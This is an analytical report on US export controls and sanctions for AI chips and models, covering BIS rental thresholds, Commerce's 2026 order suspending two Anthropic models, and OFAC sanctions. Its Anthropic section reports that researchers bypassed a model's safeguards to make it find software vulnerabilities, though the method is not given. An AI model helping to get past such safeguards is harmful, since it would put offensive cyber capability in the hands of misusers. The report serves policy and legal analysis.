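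Suppose a data center in Japan, where the destination alone does not require a license, rents 700 H100s to one Chinese customer. Their combined TPP of 11,082,400 is below the threshold, so section 744.24 does not apply. But section 744.23 may, because BIS reads it as covering a data center in which one Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. If the data center has only those 700 chips, BIS would require a license to export them. If it has 2,000, the customer uses 35 percent of the computing power and neither section requires a license.

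BIS presumably kept both tests because each covers a case the other misses. The 50 percent test covers a small data center built for one Chinese customer, while the fixed threshold covers a very large one in which Chinese companies use thousands of chips but are a minority of the customers. The fixed threshold applies to the total number of chips that covered customers use. If a second Chinese company rented 58 chips in the 2,000-chip data center, the total would reach 758 and section 744.24 would apply, even though neither customer exceeded the threshold alone.

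Suppose an operator has two sites with 400 H100s each, all rented to Chinese companies. Each site provides 6,332,800 TPP. If the sites are "linked data centers", BIS counts their combined 12,665,600 TPP, so the operator's supplier needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The connection can be purely digital. Two sites that merely have the same owner don't seem to meet that description, but many cloud companies run their sites as one pool so that they can move work between them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

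A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators. Neither test would apply as long as the sites remained unlinked and the company used less than half of each. The company could run separate experiments or serve users from every site. Training one large model would be harder because the chips would have to communicate frequently, and connecting the sites to allow this might make them linked data centers.

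The hardest case is a permitted customer that works for a Chinese company. For example, a Singaporean AI developer might rent 1,000 H100s in Japan and use all of them to train a model for a Chinese carmaker. No Chinese company logs in to the data center, but section 744.24 covers access "to or for" the companies it targets. Holland & Knight reports that BIS extends this to a customer that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or provides models to it. A chip seller with reason to know about the carmaker would therefore need a license. The seller would have to learn who the data center's customers are and whom they work for.

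If the developer used only 300 of the chips for the carmaker, the natural reading would count those 300, and the arrangement would fall below the threshold. Counting is much harder if the developer trains a general model on all 1,000 and later licenses it to a Chinese bank and fifty other customers. BIS mentions providing models to a Chinese company in its explanation, so the bank seems to be covered. But it would be strange to say the developer used 1,000 chips for a customer it had not met when the training ended.

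### A service or a transfer

BIS has a straightforward legal argument when a company ships new chips, because the seller is exporting a physical object, whatever the data center sells. ECRA allows BIS to control exports, and BIS has long required licenses for otherwise unrestricted goods when the exporter knows that the buyer will use them in missiles or chemical weapons. Section 744.24 adds another prohibited use.

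For chips already abroad, the argument also relies on ECRA's coverage of in-country transfers, including those by foreigners. ECRA's definition of a transfer includes a change of end use, and WilmerHale quotes BIS's statement in the rule that a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" is an in-country transfer. On this argument, a Malaysian operator transfers its chips when it begins to rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies, even though the chips have not moved and the operator still owns them.

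WilmerHale objects that BIS appears to be expanding its authority under ECRA by regulating a service that non-US companies provide. Jones Day similarly describes licenses "based on services provided through the use of items". ECRA lets BIS control some activities as well as items, but only those of US persons connected with matters such as weapons and foreign military or intelligence services. A Malaysian cloud company is not a US person, and its Chinese customer may be a video game studio with no such connection. Because Congress specified which activities BIS could control, it arguably left out ordinary computing services.

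The operator could also argue that its use of the chips has not changed, since it ran a commercial data center before the Chinese customer arrived and still runs one. If a new customer is enough to change the end use, BIS could apply the same argument to a foreign factory that uses a US machine tool and finds a Chinese buyer for its parts. BIS's best answer is that a company that rents whole servers for months and chooses everything that runs on them is much more like the user of a machine than a buyer of its products. That answer is weaker for a customer who sends occasional questions to a model that the operator runs.

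BIS's legal authority is weakest over rentals that began before the rule. Data centers that already provided "significant" computing power to the covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. They have not received new chips, and their customers and their use of the chips may be the same as before, so it is hard to identify a transfer. WilmerHale observes that BIS did not specify which prohibition these licenses would lift. BIS did specify a penalty, and Morrison Foerster quotes it as saying that data centers that continue without a license may "face future export restrictions". BIS has more power to withhold the next shipment of chips than to punish an operator for continuing a rental that was lawful when it began. That threat may be enough to make an operator comply if it needs new chips every few years.

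A court might not rule on any of this soon. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act's procedures for challenging a regulation, so a judge may first consider the question when a company contests a penalty. Companies that depend on US chips have good reason to avoid that.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS this authority explicitly. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items, as well as their export, reexport and transfer. BIS could issue licenses for remote access and impose penalties. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version.

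BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed a change in the law. That inference is more convincing because BIS had said for years that computing services were outside its regulations. But agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, to prevent challenges in court. The bill is also broader than the rule. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes it as covering foreigners' access through the internet or cloud services to any item subject to the EAR, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects it to cover computing power hosted in the United States. BIS could have wanted the bill for data centers in Virginia while believing that ECRA already covered those in Malaysia. Its support for the bill therefore weakens its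 legal position but doesn't settle whether it already had the power.

The bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. Parts of the idea could become law sooner through the annual defense bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were circulating language from several chip bills to add to it, including a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently bar China from remote access to the most advanced chips. House leaders of both parties supported adding some chip restrictions. Such a law would give the government a much firmer basis for controlling future rentals, but it would not establish what BIS's 2023 wording meant.

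### Rentals that BIS says were already unlawful

BIS presents its 50 percent test as an explanation of the 2023 rule, not as a new requirement. If BIS is right, a supplier that sent 700 H100s to a data center in 2024, knowing they were all for a Chinese customer, needed a license and probably did not have one. BIS generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it can still act on any sale made since the rule took effect in November 2023.

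*BIS Buys a New Toaster* criticizes this position as retroactive. Wiley states that, before the November 2026 rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access to users in places where the chips themselves could not be sent. BIS's advisory opinions and its 2023 public question about cloud providers support that view. The phrase "for an entity" also specifies no percentage, so a supplier reading the regulation in 2024 could not have learned that 51 percent of a data center's computing power required a license and 49 percent did not.

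BIS's interpretation does not directly contradict its old advice, however. The advice to operators was that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, while the 2023 rule required suppliers to get a license before exporting chips for Chinese companies. An operator could therefore lawfully rent out servers that its supplier could not lawfully deliver for that purpose without a license. The criticism is strongest where BIS pursues an operator for renting out chips it already had, or a supplier whose Chinese customer used slightly more than half of a shared data center, and weakest where a supplier knew that an entire data center was being built for one Chinese company.

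If a case reached court, BIS could not count on the judge to accept its interpretation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable, among other conditions. The Court also said a new interpretation does not deserve deference if it creates unfair surprise. Companies that relied on seventeen years of BIS advice could argue unfair surprise.

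Companies have to decide whether to disclose their rental arrangements before a court rules on whether BIS is right about the 2023 rule. Voluntary disclosure, which BIS recommends, usually reduces a penalty, but a company that discloses an arrangement as a violation comes close to conceding that BIS is right. It can preserve its argument by not disclosing, but then it risks a larger penalty if the argument fails.

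## Whether access to an AI model can be controlled as an export

When a person in Toronto sends a question to an AI model in a Virginia data center, the chips, software and model weights stay in Virginia, and only an answer crosses the border. Unlike a Chinese company that rents H100s in Malaysia, this person is not using exported hardware. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless told Anthropic, a US developer, that it needed an export license to give foreigners this kind of access to its two newest models.

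A developer can share a model with foreigners in three ways, and export law treats them differently. It can send a copy of the weights to a server abroad, which is an export in the ordinary sense. Whoever controls that server can then run the model without the developer's help. It can let a foreign employee in California work directly with the weights or source code, which BIS may treat as a deemed export. Or it can keep the model on US servers and let foreigners query it through an app or an application programming interface (API), the connection that other companies' software uses to send prompts and receive answers. Before June 2026, the US government had never publicly treated querying a model as an export.

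### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time, in a new technology entry numbered 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the control on the grounds that competitors can often find a model's basic design in publications or reverse-engineer it, but need a large cluster of chips to train equally good weights of their own. BIS also considered weights easier to divert than chips, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

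The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer has 50,000 H100s, roughly the rule's standard allocation for an entire middle-tier country through 2027, and runs them at 40 percent of their theoretical speed:

50,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.98 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (1.98 × 10^19) ≈ 5.05 million seconds, or about 58 days

A model therefore came under the control only if its developer had used about two months of that cluster's time to train it. The developer then needed a license to send the weights to any country, with an exception for companies from close allies.

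BIS excluded open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, from the control. This followed its general practice of not controlling published information. As a result, a developer needed a license to send its unpublished weights to a customer in India but not to post them online, where users in China could also download them. The control relied on developers' commercial reasons for keeping their best weights secret.

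In its 2025 rule, BIS deliberately did not restrict queries to AI models. It wrote that people around the world would keep their access to the most advanced models through apps and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". This shows that the agency saw sending weights abroad and answering foreign users' questions as separate matters, but it doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power to restrict queries.

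BIS never enforced 4E091, and its November 2026 rule deleted the entry. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also deleted a foreign direct product rule for weights, which had extended the control to some models trained abroad. Since then, whether a developer needs a license to export unpublished weights has depended on who will receive them and for what purpose, and no longer on how much computing power was used in training.

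### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse, especially for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

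Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 12. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a license to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He expressly included deemed exports, set no end date and warned of criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

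The EAR does not count US citizens, lawful permanent residents, or certain refugees and people granted asylum as foreign persons. A French engineer at Anthropic with a green card could therefore keep using the models, while a French colleague on a temporary work visa could not. The restriction also affected Anthropic's customers. If a company in Ohio had built Fable 5 into its programming tools, those tools would send an Indian engineer's requests to the model even if he was on a work visa and never opened Anthropic's website. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing in National Law Review, advised companies to look for such indirect connections, including automated systems that choose a model without the user's input.

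Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available. Applying for licenses was hardly an alternative, because Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" and Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

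### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official similarly complained that the company's handling of the vulnerability had damaged the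 government's trust.

The government's concern makes sense. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities. If officials had good reason to think the safeguards were failing and that the company would not act, they had a case for stopping access before finishing their investigation. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government was also concerned about Mythos 5 itself because of partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

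Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The demonstration it had reviewed uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so applying the government's standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

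The company said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. In October it told California's governor that officials should have to ask a court for an order blocking a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*.

Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and said that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but it named the models, and other researchers could check the results. If the results are right, the reported bypass gave foreigners almost nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence against the fear that someone might extend the technique to more dangerous tasks. The public evidence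 for that fear was mainly officials' descriptions.

The two sides' accounts also leave open whether Anthropic was asked to fix or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused such a request, but Anthropic's two public accounts do not mention one. In a June 18 letter, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick when officials first raised the problem, whether they had given Anthropic a chance to fix it, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

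### The exemption and the withdrawal

On June 26 Lutnick exempted some users of Mythos 5. The approved list includes more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor. The exemption, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

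He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could use without a license Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but needed one for Fable 5, the version designed for the public. The list also gave the government more influence over Americans than the export rules did. Under those rules, a US company whose staff were all citizens had never needed an exemption, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to organizations the government had approved.

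Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30. According to 9to5Mac, he cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for future releases and to report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also stopped a larger number of harmless programming requests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

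Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The EAR contain no general requirement that a developer provide any of these before releasing a model to Americans.

### Is a hosted model an item subject to the EAR?

To defend the letter in court, Commerce would first have to show that the models were items subject to the EAR. The regulations cover goods, software and technology, including intangible technology. As Loveless presents the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, that coverage includes frontier models because they are the kind of capability, with civilian and military uses, that export controls exist to govern. An item doesn't need its own entry on the control list to be subject to the EAR. A file of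 weights on a server in Virginia seems to qualify because it is physically in the United States.

However, the letter named the models rather than their weights. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, says this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify the item. Commerce could answer that the weights are the information needed to use the model's software. That is reasonable for the weights, but a hosted service also includes the servers, the safeguards and the staff who run it, and most of that isn't information.

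Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce probably could not have relied on a list entry, because the administration had rescinded the Diffusion Rule in 2025. However, the entry for model weights, 4E091, was still in the published regulations in June 2026. Chris McGuire noted on ChinaTalk that the administration was contradicting itself by imposing new controls on models while declining to enforce existing ones. Even so, the entry would have been of little use to Commerce, because BIS wrote it to cover exports of weights, not API access.

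Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could invoke section 734.7 of the EAR, which excludes published software and technology. Publishing under that section means making the information itself available without restricting its further distribution. Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, but subscribers received only the model's answers, not its weights. The exclusion is therefore a much stronger defense for a developer that posts its weights online than for Anthropic, whose case is poor. It is particularly poor for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

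### Is answering a question an export?

Commerce's case is weakest on whether access to a hosted model is an export. An export requires sending an item abroad or releasing technology, and a user in Toronto receives neither the weights nor the source code. BIS's 2016 explanation of "release", which Harvard Law Review cites, also weakens the government's position. BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one either, because the foreigner has to learn something about the technology itself.

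Querying Fable 5 also looks much like using the hosted software that BIS's advisory opinions had long placed outside the EAR. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on BIS's website and takes the pending Remote Access Security Act as further evidence that BIS lacked authority over such access.

The government also couldn't use BIS's later argument about chip rentals, that a new use can amount to an in-country transfer. Such a transfer has to happen within a foreign country, so the argument can't cover a server in Virginia. It could matter if Anthropic or a cloud company kept a copy of the model in Frankfurt, but then someone would already have exported the weights.

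Commerce could point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If repeated access lets a competitor reproduce much of what a model can do, access begins to resemble a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Companies distribute programs as object code, which computers can run but people can't easily read. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, yet the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation is even less like a transfer of the underlying technology, because the competitor gets an imitation of the model without recovering its weights.

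A better argument for the government, which Rozenshtein discusses, is that Anthropic releases technology to a user when an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. An American engineer who advised a foreign client by telephone could violate the EAR in the same way, but he would need a license only for the controlled information he gave. Most of Fable 5's users were asking for help with things like spreadsheets and contracts. To justify a ban on every answer, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the dispute would again be about the Amazon report.

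The government has a much better case for controlling access by Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of them work directly with the weights, and Harvard Law Review accepts that giving them this access is probably a release of technology. The case still depends on how weights are classified. BIS listed them as technology in 4E091, but the same rule described AI models as "software programs". If weights are more like object code, because people can't read them and a computer can run them, showing them to a foreign employee in California is not a deemed export. Rozenshtein also points out that a strict rule could exclude some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards, and would over time make it harder for US developers to hire foreign talent.

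### The two provisions Commerce cited

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Section 4817 concerns emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls and gives as an example informing a person that a license is required. This helps Commerce on one important point, because it shows that Congress had is-informed letters in mind.

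But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public notice and comment. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process before it restricted the two models and, if not, why it thought it could skip the process. Commerce might say that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comments, but the word "interim" describes the control and does not obviously remove the need to identify the technology first. The section also doesn't define an export more broadly than the rest of ECRA, so Commerce would still have to show that access to a model is an export.

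BIS has a less improvised way to control a new technology than Lutnick's letter, which went only to Anthropic. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish technical criteria that apply to every developer. BIS used that category in January 2020 for certain software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images. With a public entry, OpenAI and Google would also have known whether their models were covered.

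Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported cyber capabilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner, including a nurse in Toronto and an Australian government agency. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used is-informed letters fairly regularly, often for sales to particular Chinese companies, but never this broadly.

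The government's best defense of that breadth is the risk of diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account with a Canadian address, and if Anthropic couldn't tell him from a real Canadian, a restriction limited to China would be easy to evade. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick said that Commerce had assessed "diversion risks", which fits this argument. But the argument is stronger for stricter identity checks than for a license requirement covering every foreign person, including employees whose identities Anthropic already knew.

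A more suitable power may have been BIS's authority to control the support that US persons, such as Anthropic, give to foreign military-intelligence services. An order under that authority would not have depended on the doubtful claim that a query is an export. It would also have been much narrower, because it could have covered only services connected with those intelligence users.

### Source code and free speech

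Courts considered a related question in the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials too much discretion and did not guarantee a prompt court decision. The court later withdrew that opinion so it could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules first. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government may have more room to regulate code because of what the code does.

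These cases offer limited help to a developer that wants to export its weights, because a programmer can learn from reading source code but would learn almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. The free speech argument is stronger for a model's answers, which are often ordinary prose, and for American customers who want to receive them. *Bernstein* is no longer binding precedent, but the court's concern about official discretion applies well to the Anthropic letters. Lutnick gave no public criteria for granting a license and kept the power to revise the approved list at will.

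Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked the court to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The US company has employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

Legion also claimed that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA exempts from control. Harvard Law Review treats this exemption as limiting sanctions but not the EAR. But ECRA generally bars BIS from controlling what IEEPA exempts, so Legion could use the same argument against an export control. A court would have to decide whether an answer a model composes on request counts as informational material. Lutnick withdrew the order seven days after Legion sued, which removed the company's immediate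 need for an injunction.

### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group of customers, after showing the government what the new models could do. OpenAI said, as quoted by Mayer Brown, that at the government's request it was starting with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Semafor called them government-approved partners, which implies more government control than OpenAI's wording does. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step before wider availability in the following weeks, and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

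Commerce is not known to have sent OpenAI an order, and an executive order of June 2 had made cooperation on new models voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor to shut down its best models with about 90 minutes' notice, so it had good reason to agree. It agreed even though, according to Axios, it considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

The request also reached further than an export control could. Commerce had no power under the EAR to stop OpenAI from selling GPT-5.6 to an American company for its American staff, but the arrangement made such a company wait unless it was a chosen partner. A company kept waiting had no license denial to appeal, and because OpenAI had agreed to the delay, the company would have had trouble identifying a government decision to challenge in court.

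## What OFAC can do that BIS cannot

The dispute over Anthropic's models depended on whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. OFAC would not have to settle that, because IEEPA lets the President forbid Americans to provide services to a foreign person, and running a model for a customer is a service even if no controlled item leaves the United States. If OFAC added an Anthropic customer in Toronto to the SDN List, Anthropic would have to close the account at once.

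### How a designation works

After declaring the national emergency that IEEPA requires, the President issues an executive order that sets out who may be sanctioned and for what conduct. Executive Order 13694, issued in 2015, addresses harmful cyber activity from abroad. Among other things, it covers companies that knowingly profit from trade secrets stolen by "cyber-enabled means", if the theft seriously threatens US security or the economy.

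Such orders usually leave the choice of targets to the Treasury, in consultation with State or Justice. OFAC's investigators assemble the evidence, which is often partly classified, and the agency decides whether the evidence meets the order's criteria. The target normally gets no warning, because it could use the time to move its money.

Once OFAC publishes the name, US persons must block any property of the target that they hold. The target still owns the property but can't use, sell or move it. OFAC defines property to include goods, real estate, intangible assets and contingent interests, so a data center company could lose the use of a deposit on new servers as well as its bank balance. US persons also may not provide funds, goods or services to the target or receive any from it. "US persons" covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, US companies and their foreign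 branches, and anyone in the United States. An American engineer working for the target in Singapore would generally have to stop.

OFAC also treats as blocked any company in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, even if the company is on no list. Suppose a blocked investor owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a data center operator. The investor's economic share of the operator is only 25 percent, but the operator is still blocked, because the holding company is itself blocked and OFAC counts its entire stake. Control alone does not trigger the rule, so a company run by a blocked chairman with 49 percent of the shares would not be blocked automatically, though OFAC might designate it by name. BIS modeled its 2025 affiliates rule on this one.

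Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can penalize a company that did not know it was dealing with a blocked person. BIS's section 744.24, by contrast, depends on the seller's knowledge. The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Willful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. OFAC brings few public cases. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) counts 14 settlements or penalties in 2025.

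OFAC can authorize transactions that its sanctions prohibit. A *general license* authorizes a type of transaction, such as winding down old contracts by a certain date, for everyone who meets its terms, while a *specific license* authorizes a particular applicant's transaction. A sanctioned company can also petition for removal by showing that OFAC had its facts wrong or that circumstances have changed. It can also sue, but judges usually give OFAC considerable latitude on national security.

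### Why foreign banks comply

Ordinary sanctions, called primary sanctions, apply only to dealings with some connection to the United States, and a payment in dollars usually has one. If a bank in Kuala Lumpur sends dollars to a bank in Jakarta, the money typically passes through *correspondent accounts*, which foreign banks keep at banks in New York. A foreign bank that hides a blocked customer's part in such a payment can cause the New York bank to break US law. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion over dollar transactions for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

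*Secondary sanctions* work without that connection. The US government threatens to cut a foreign business off from the US market or financial system if it deals with certain targets, even in yuan. In December 2023 President Biden added such a threat to the Russia sanctions, aimed at foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base. OFAC marks these targets on its sanctions list. Cyprus Union of Shipowners' *US Treasury Report* (2026) reproduces the entry for Adama Bagayoko, a Malian man whom OFAC had linked to the Russian mercenary company Wagner. His entry carried the tag "Secondary sanctions risk" until OFAC removed him from the list in February 2026.

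Banks often refuse business that the law would allow, because one data center company brings in far less than a bank would lose without access to dollars. The threat of losing that access works less well on a bank with little to lose. In 2012 the Treasury cut off China's Bank of Kunlun from the US financial system for serving Iranian banks, but it kept handling Iranian trade. A Chinese AI company could pay domestic suppliers through such a bank, but a large Singaporean bank or a foundry such as TSMC could hardly risk being cut off.

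### One company on four lists

Suppose a data center operator called Orchid is based and publicly traded in Singapore and has a sales office in California. A Chinese technology group owns 30 percent of it, and no one owns a majority. Even before BIS or OFAC puts it on a list, Orchid needs a BIS license to receive H200s in Singapore, but it can hold dollars and buy US cloud and AI services.

| If Orchid is on | Can it buy US AI chips? | Can it hold dollars? | Can it rent US cloud services? | Can it use a US AI model? |
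|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's Entity List | Only with a license, which BIS will usually refuse | Yes | Generally yes, if it receives no controlled items | Generally yes over the internet, but unpublished weights need a license |
| OFAC's SDN List | No, unless OFAC authorizes the sale and BIS grants any license it requires | US banks must freeze its money, and most foreign banks will avoid it | No, unless OFAC authorizes it | No, unless an exemption or OFAC license applies |
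| Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies | Same as before | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Same license requirement, but sellers must check for military use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the Entity List has gaps for chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that BIS listed Megaspeed without "Footnote 4", a designation that extends the listing to more foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that without it the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia processors, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. But BIS's separate rule on advanced chips already covers those processors wherever they are made, so the omission matters mainly for weaker foreign-made chips.

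OFAC's list of military-industrial companies covers firms in China's defense and surveillance technology sectors. It only bars US persons from buying or selling those firms' publicly traded securities. An American pension fund could not buy Orchid's shares, but Nvidia could sell Orchid servers if BIS agreed. The 50 percent rule doesn't apply, so a subsidiary is covered only if it is listed by name.

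The Pentagon keeps a list of Chinese military companies under section 1260H of a 2021 defense law. It added Tencent in 2025 and Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms* (Avcıoğlu, 2026). The main legal consequence is that the Pentagon may not buy from listed companies. According to Mondaq's *Department Of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026), a listing also makes OFAC more likely to restrict a company's securities and may lead suppliers to treat the company as a military end user under the EAR. Orchid's sales office matters because the Pentagon can list only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States.

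A US company may still refuse a customer that the law allows it to serve. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50 percent owned by firms from China or other countries where it doesn't offer its models. That ownership rule would not exclude Orchid, but it would exclude a wholly owned subsidiary of Orchid's Chinese shareholder.

### AI services in Iran and Cuba

In Iran and Cuba, people can lose access to US services without being on any list. OFAC's Iran regulations generally forbid US persons to export services to the country. Its Cuba regulations, which are based on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, forbid most dealings in which Cuba or a Cuban national has an interest. A US developer would therefore need an exemption or a license to sell a model subscription to a university in Tehran or Havana. OpenAI and Anthropic have long left both countries off their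 lists of where they offer service.

Both embargoes exempt informational materials, such as books, films and news. OFAC has long read this exemption to cover only works fully created before the transaction. An American publisher can sell a finished novel to a reader in Tehran but needs authorization to write one at his request. On that reading, an answer that a model writes after the user asks is not exempt. A developer could reply that Congress meant to protect the exchange of information in any format, and that an explanation of a poem does not become dangerous because a computer has just written it. That argument is weaker when the model runs a factory's software.

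The exemption offers more protection to someone who posts open weights online. The weights exist before anyone downloads them, and published software is generally outside the EAR, so it avoids another limit in OFAC's Iran regulations. It is unsettled whether a file of numbers that performs work for its user counts as "informational".

OFAC's general licenses for internet communications leave a similar gap. The Iran license of September 2022, General License D-2, covers services such as social media, video calls, online learning and automated translation. OFAC added a similar list to its Cuba regulations in May 2024. Neither text mentions general-purpose AI models. There is a good case that they cover a model used to translate messages inside a chat app, but almost none that they cover one used to design machine parts. A chatbot can do both, so its developer would have to separate the uses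 or ask OFAC for a specific license, and most developers find it easier to block the country.

OFAC can restrict services to a country without a full embargo. Since September 2024 it has barred US persons from providing Russia with cloud services for certain business management and industrial design software. The President could similarly forbid US persons to rent computing power to Chinese AI developers. Such an order would cover a Chinese company renting H100s in Virginia, which BIS's section 744.24 does not restrict. It would not, by itself, cover a Malaysian operator that serves Chinese customers with no US person or dollar payment involved. BIS can still regulate that operator because its chips are subject to US export controls.

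### Treasury's separate investment program

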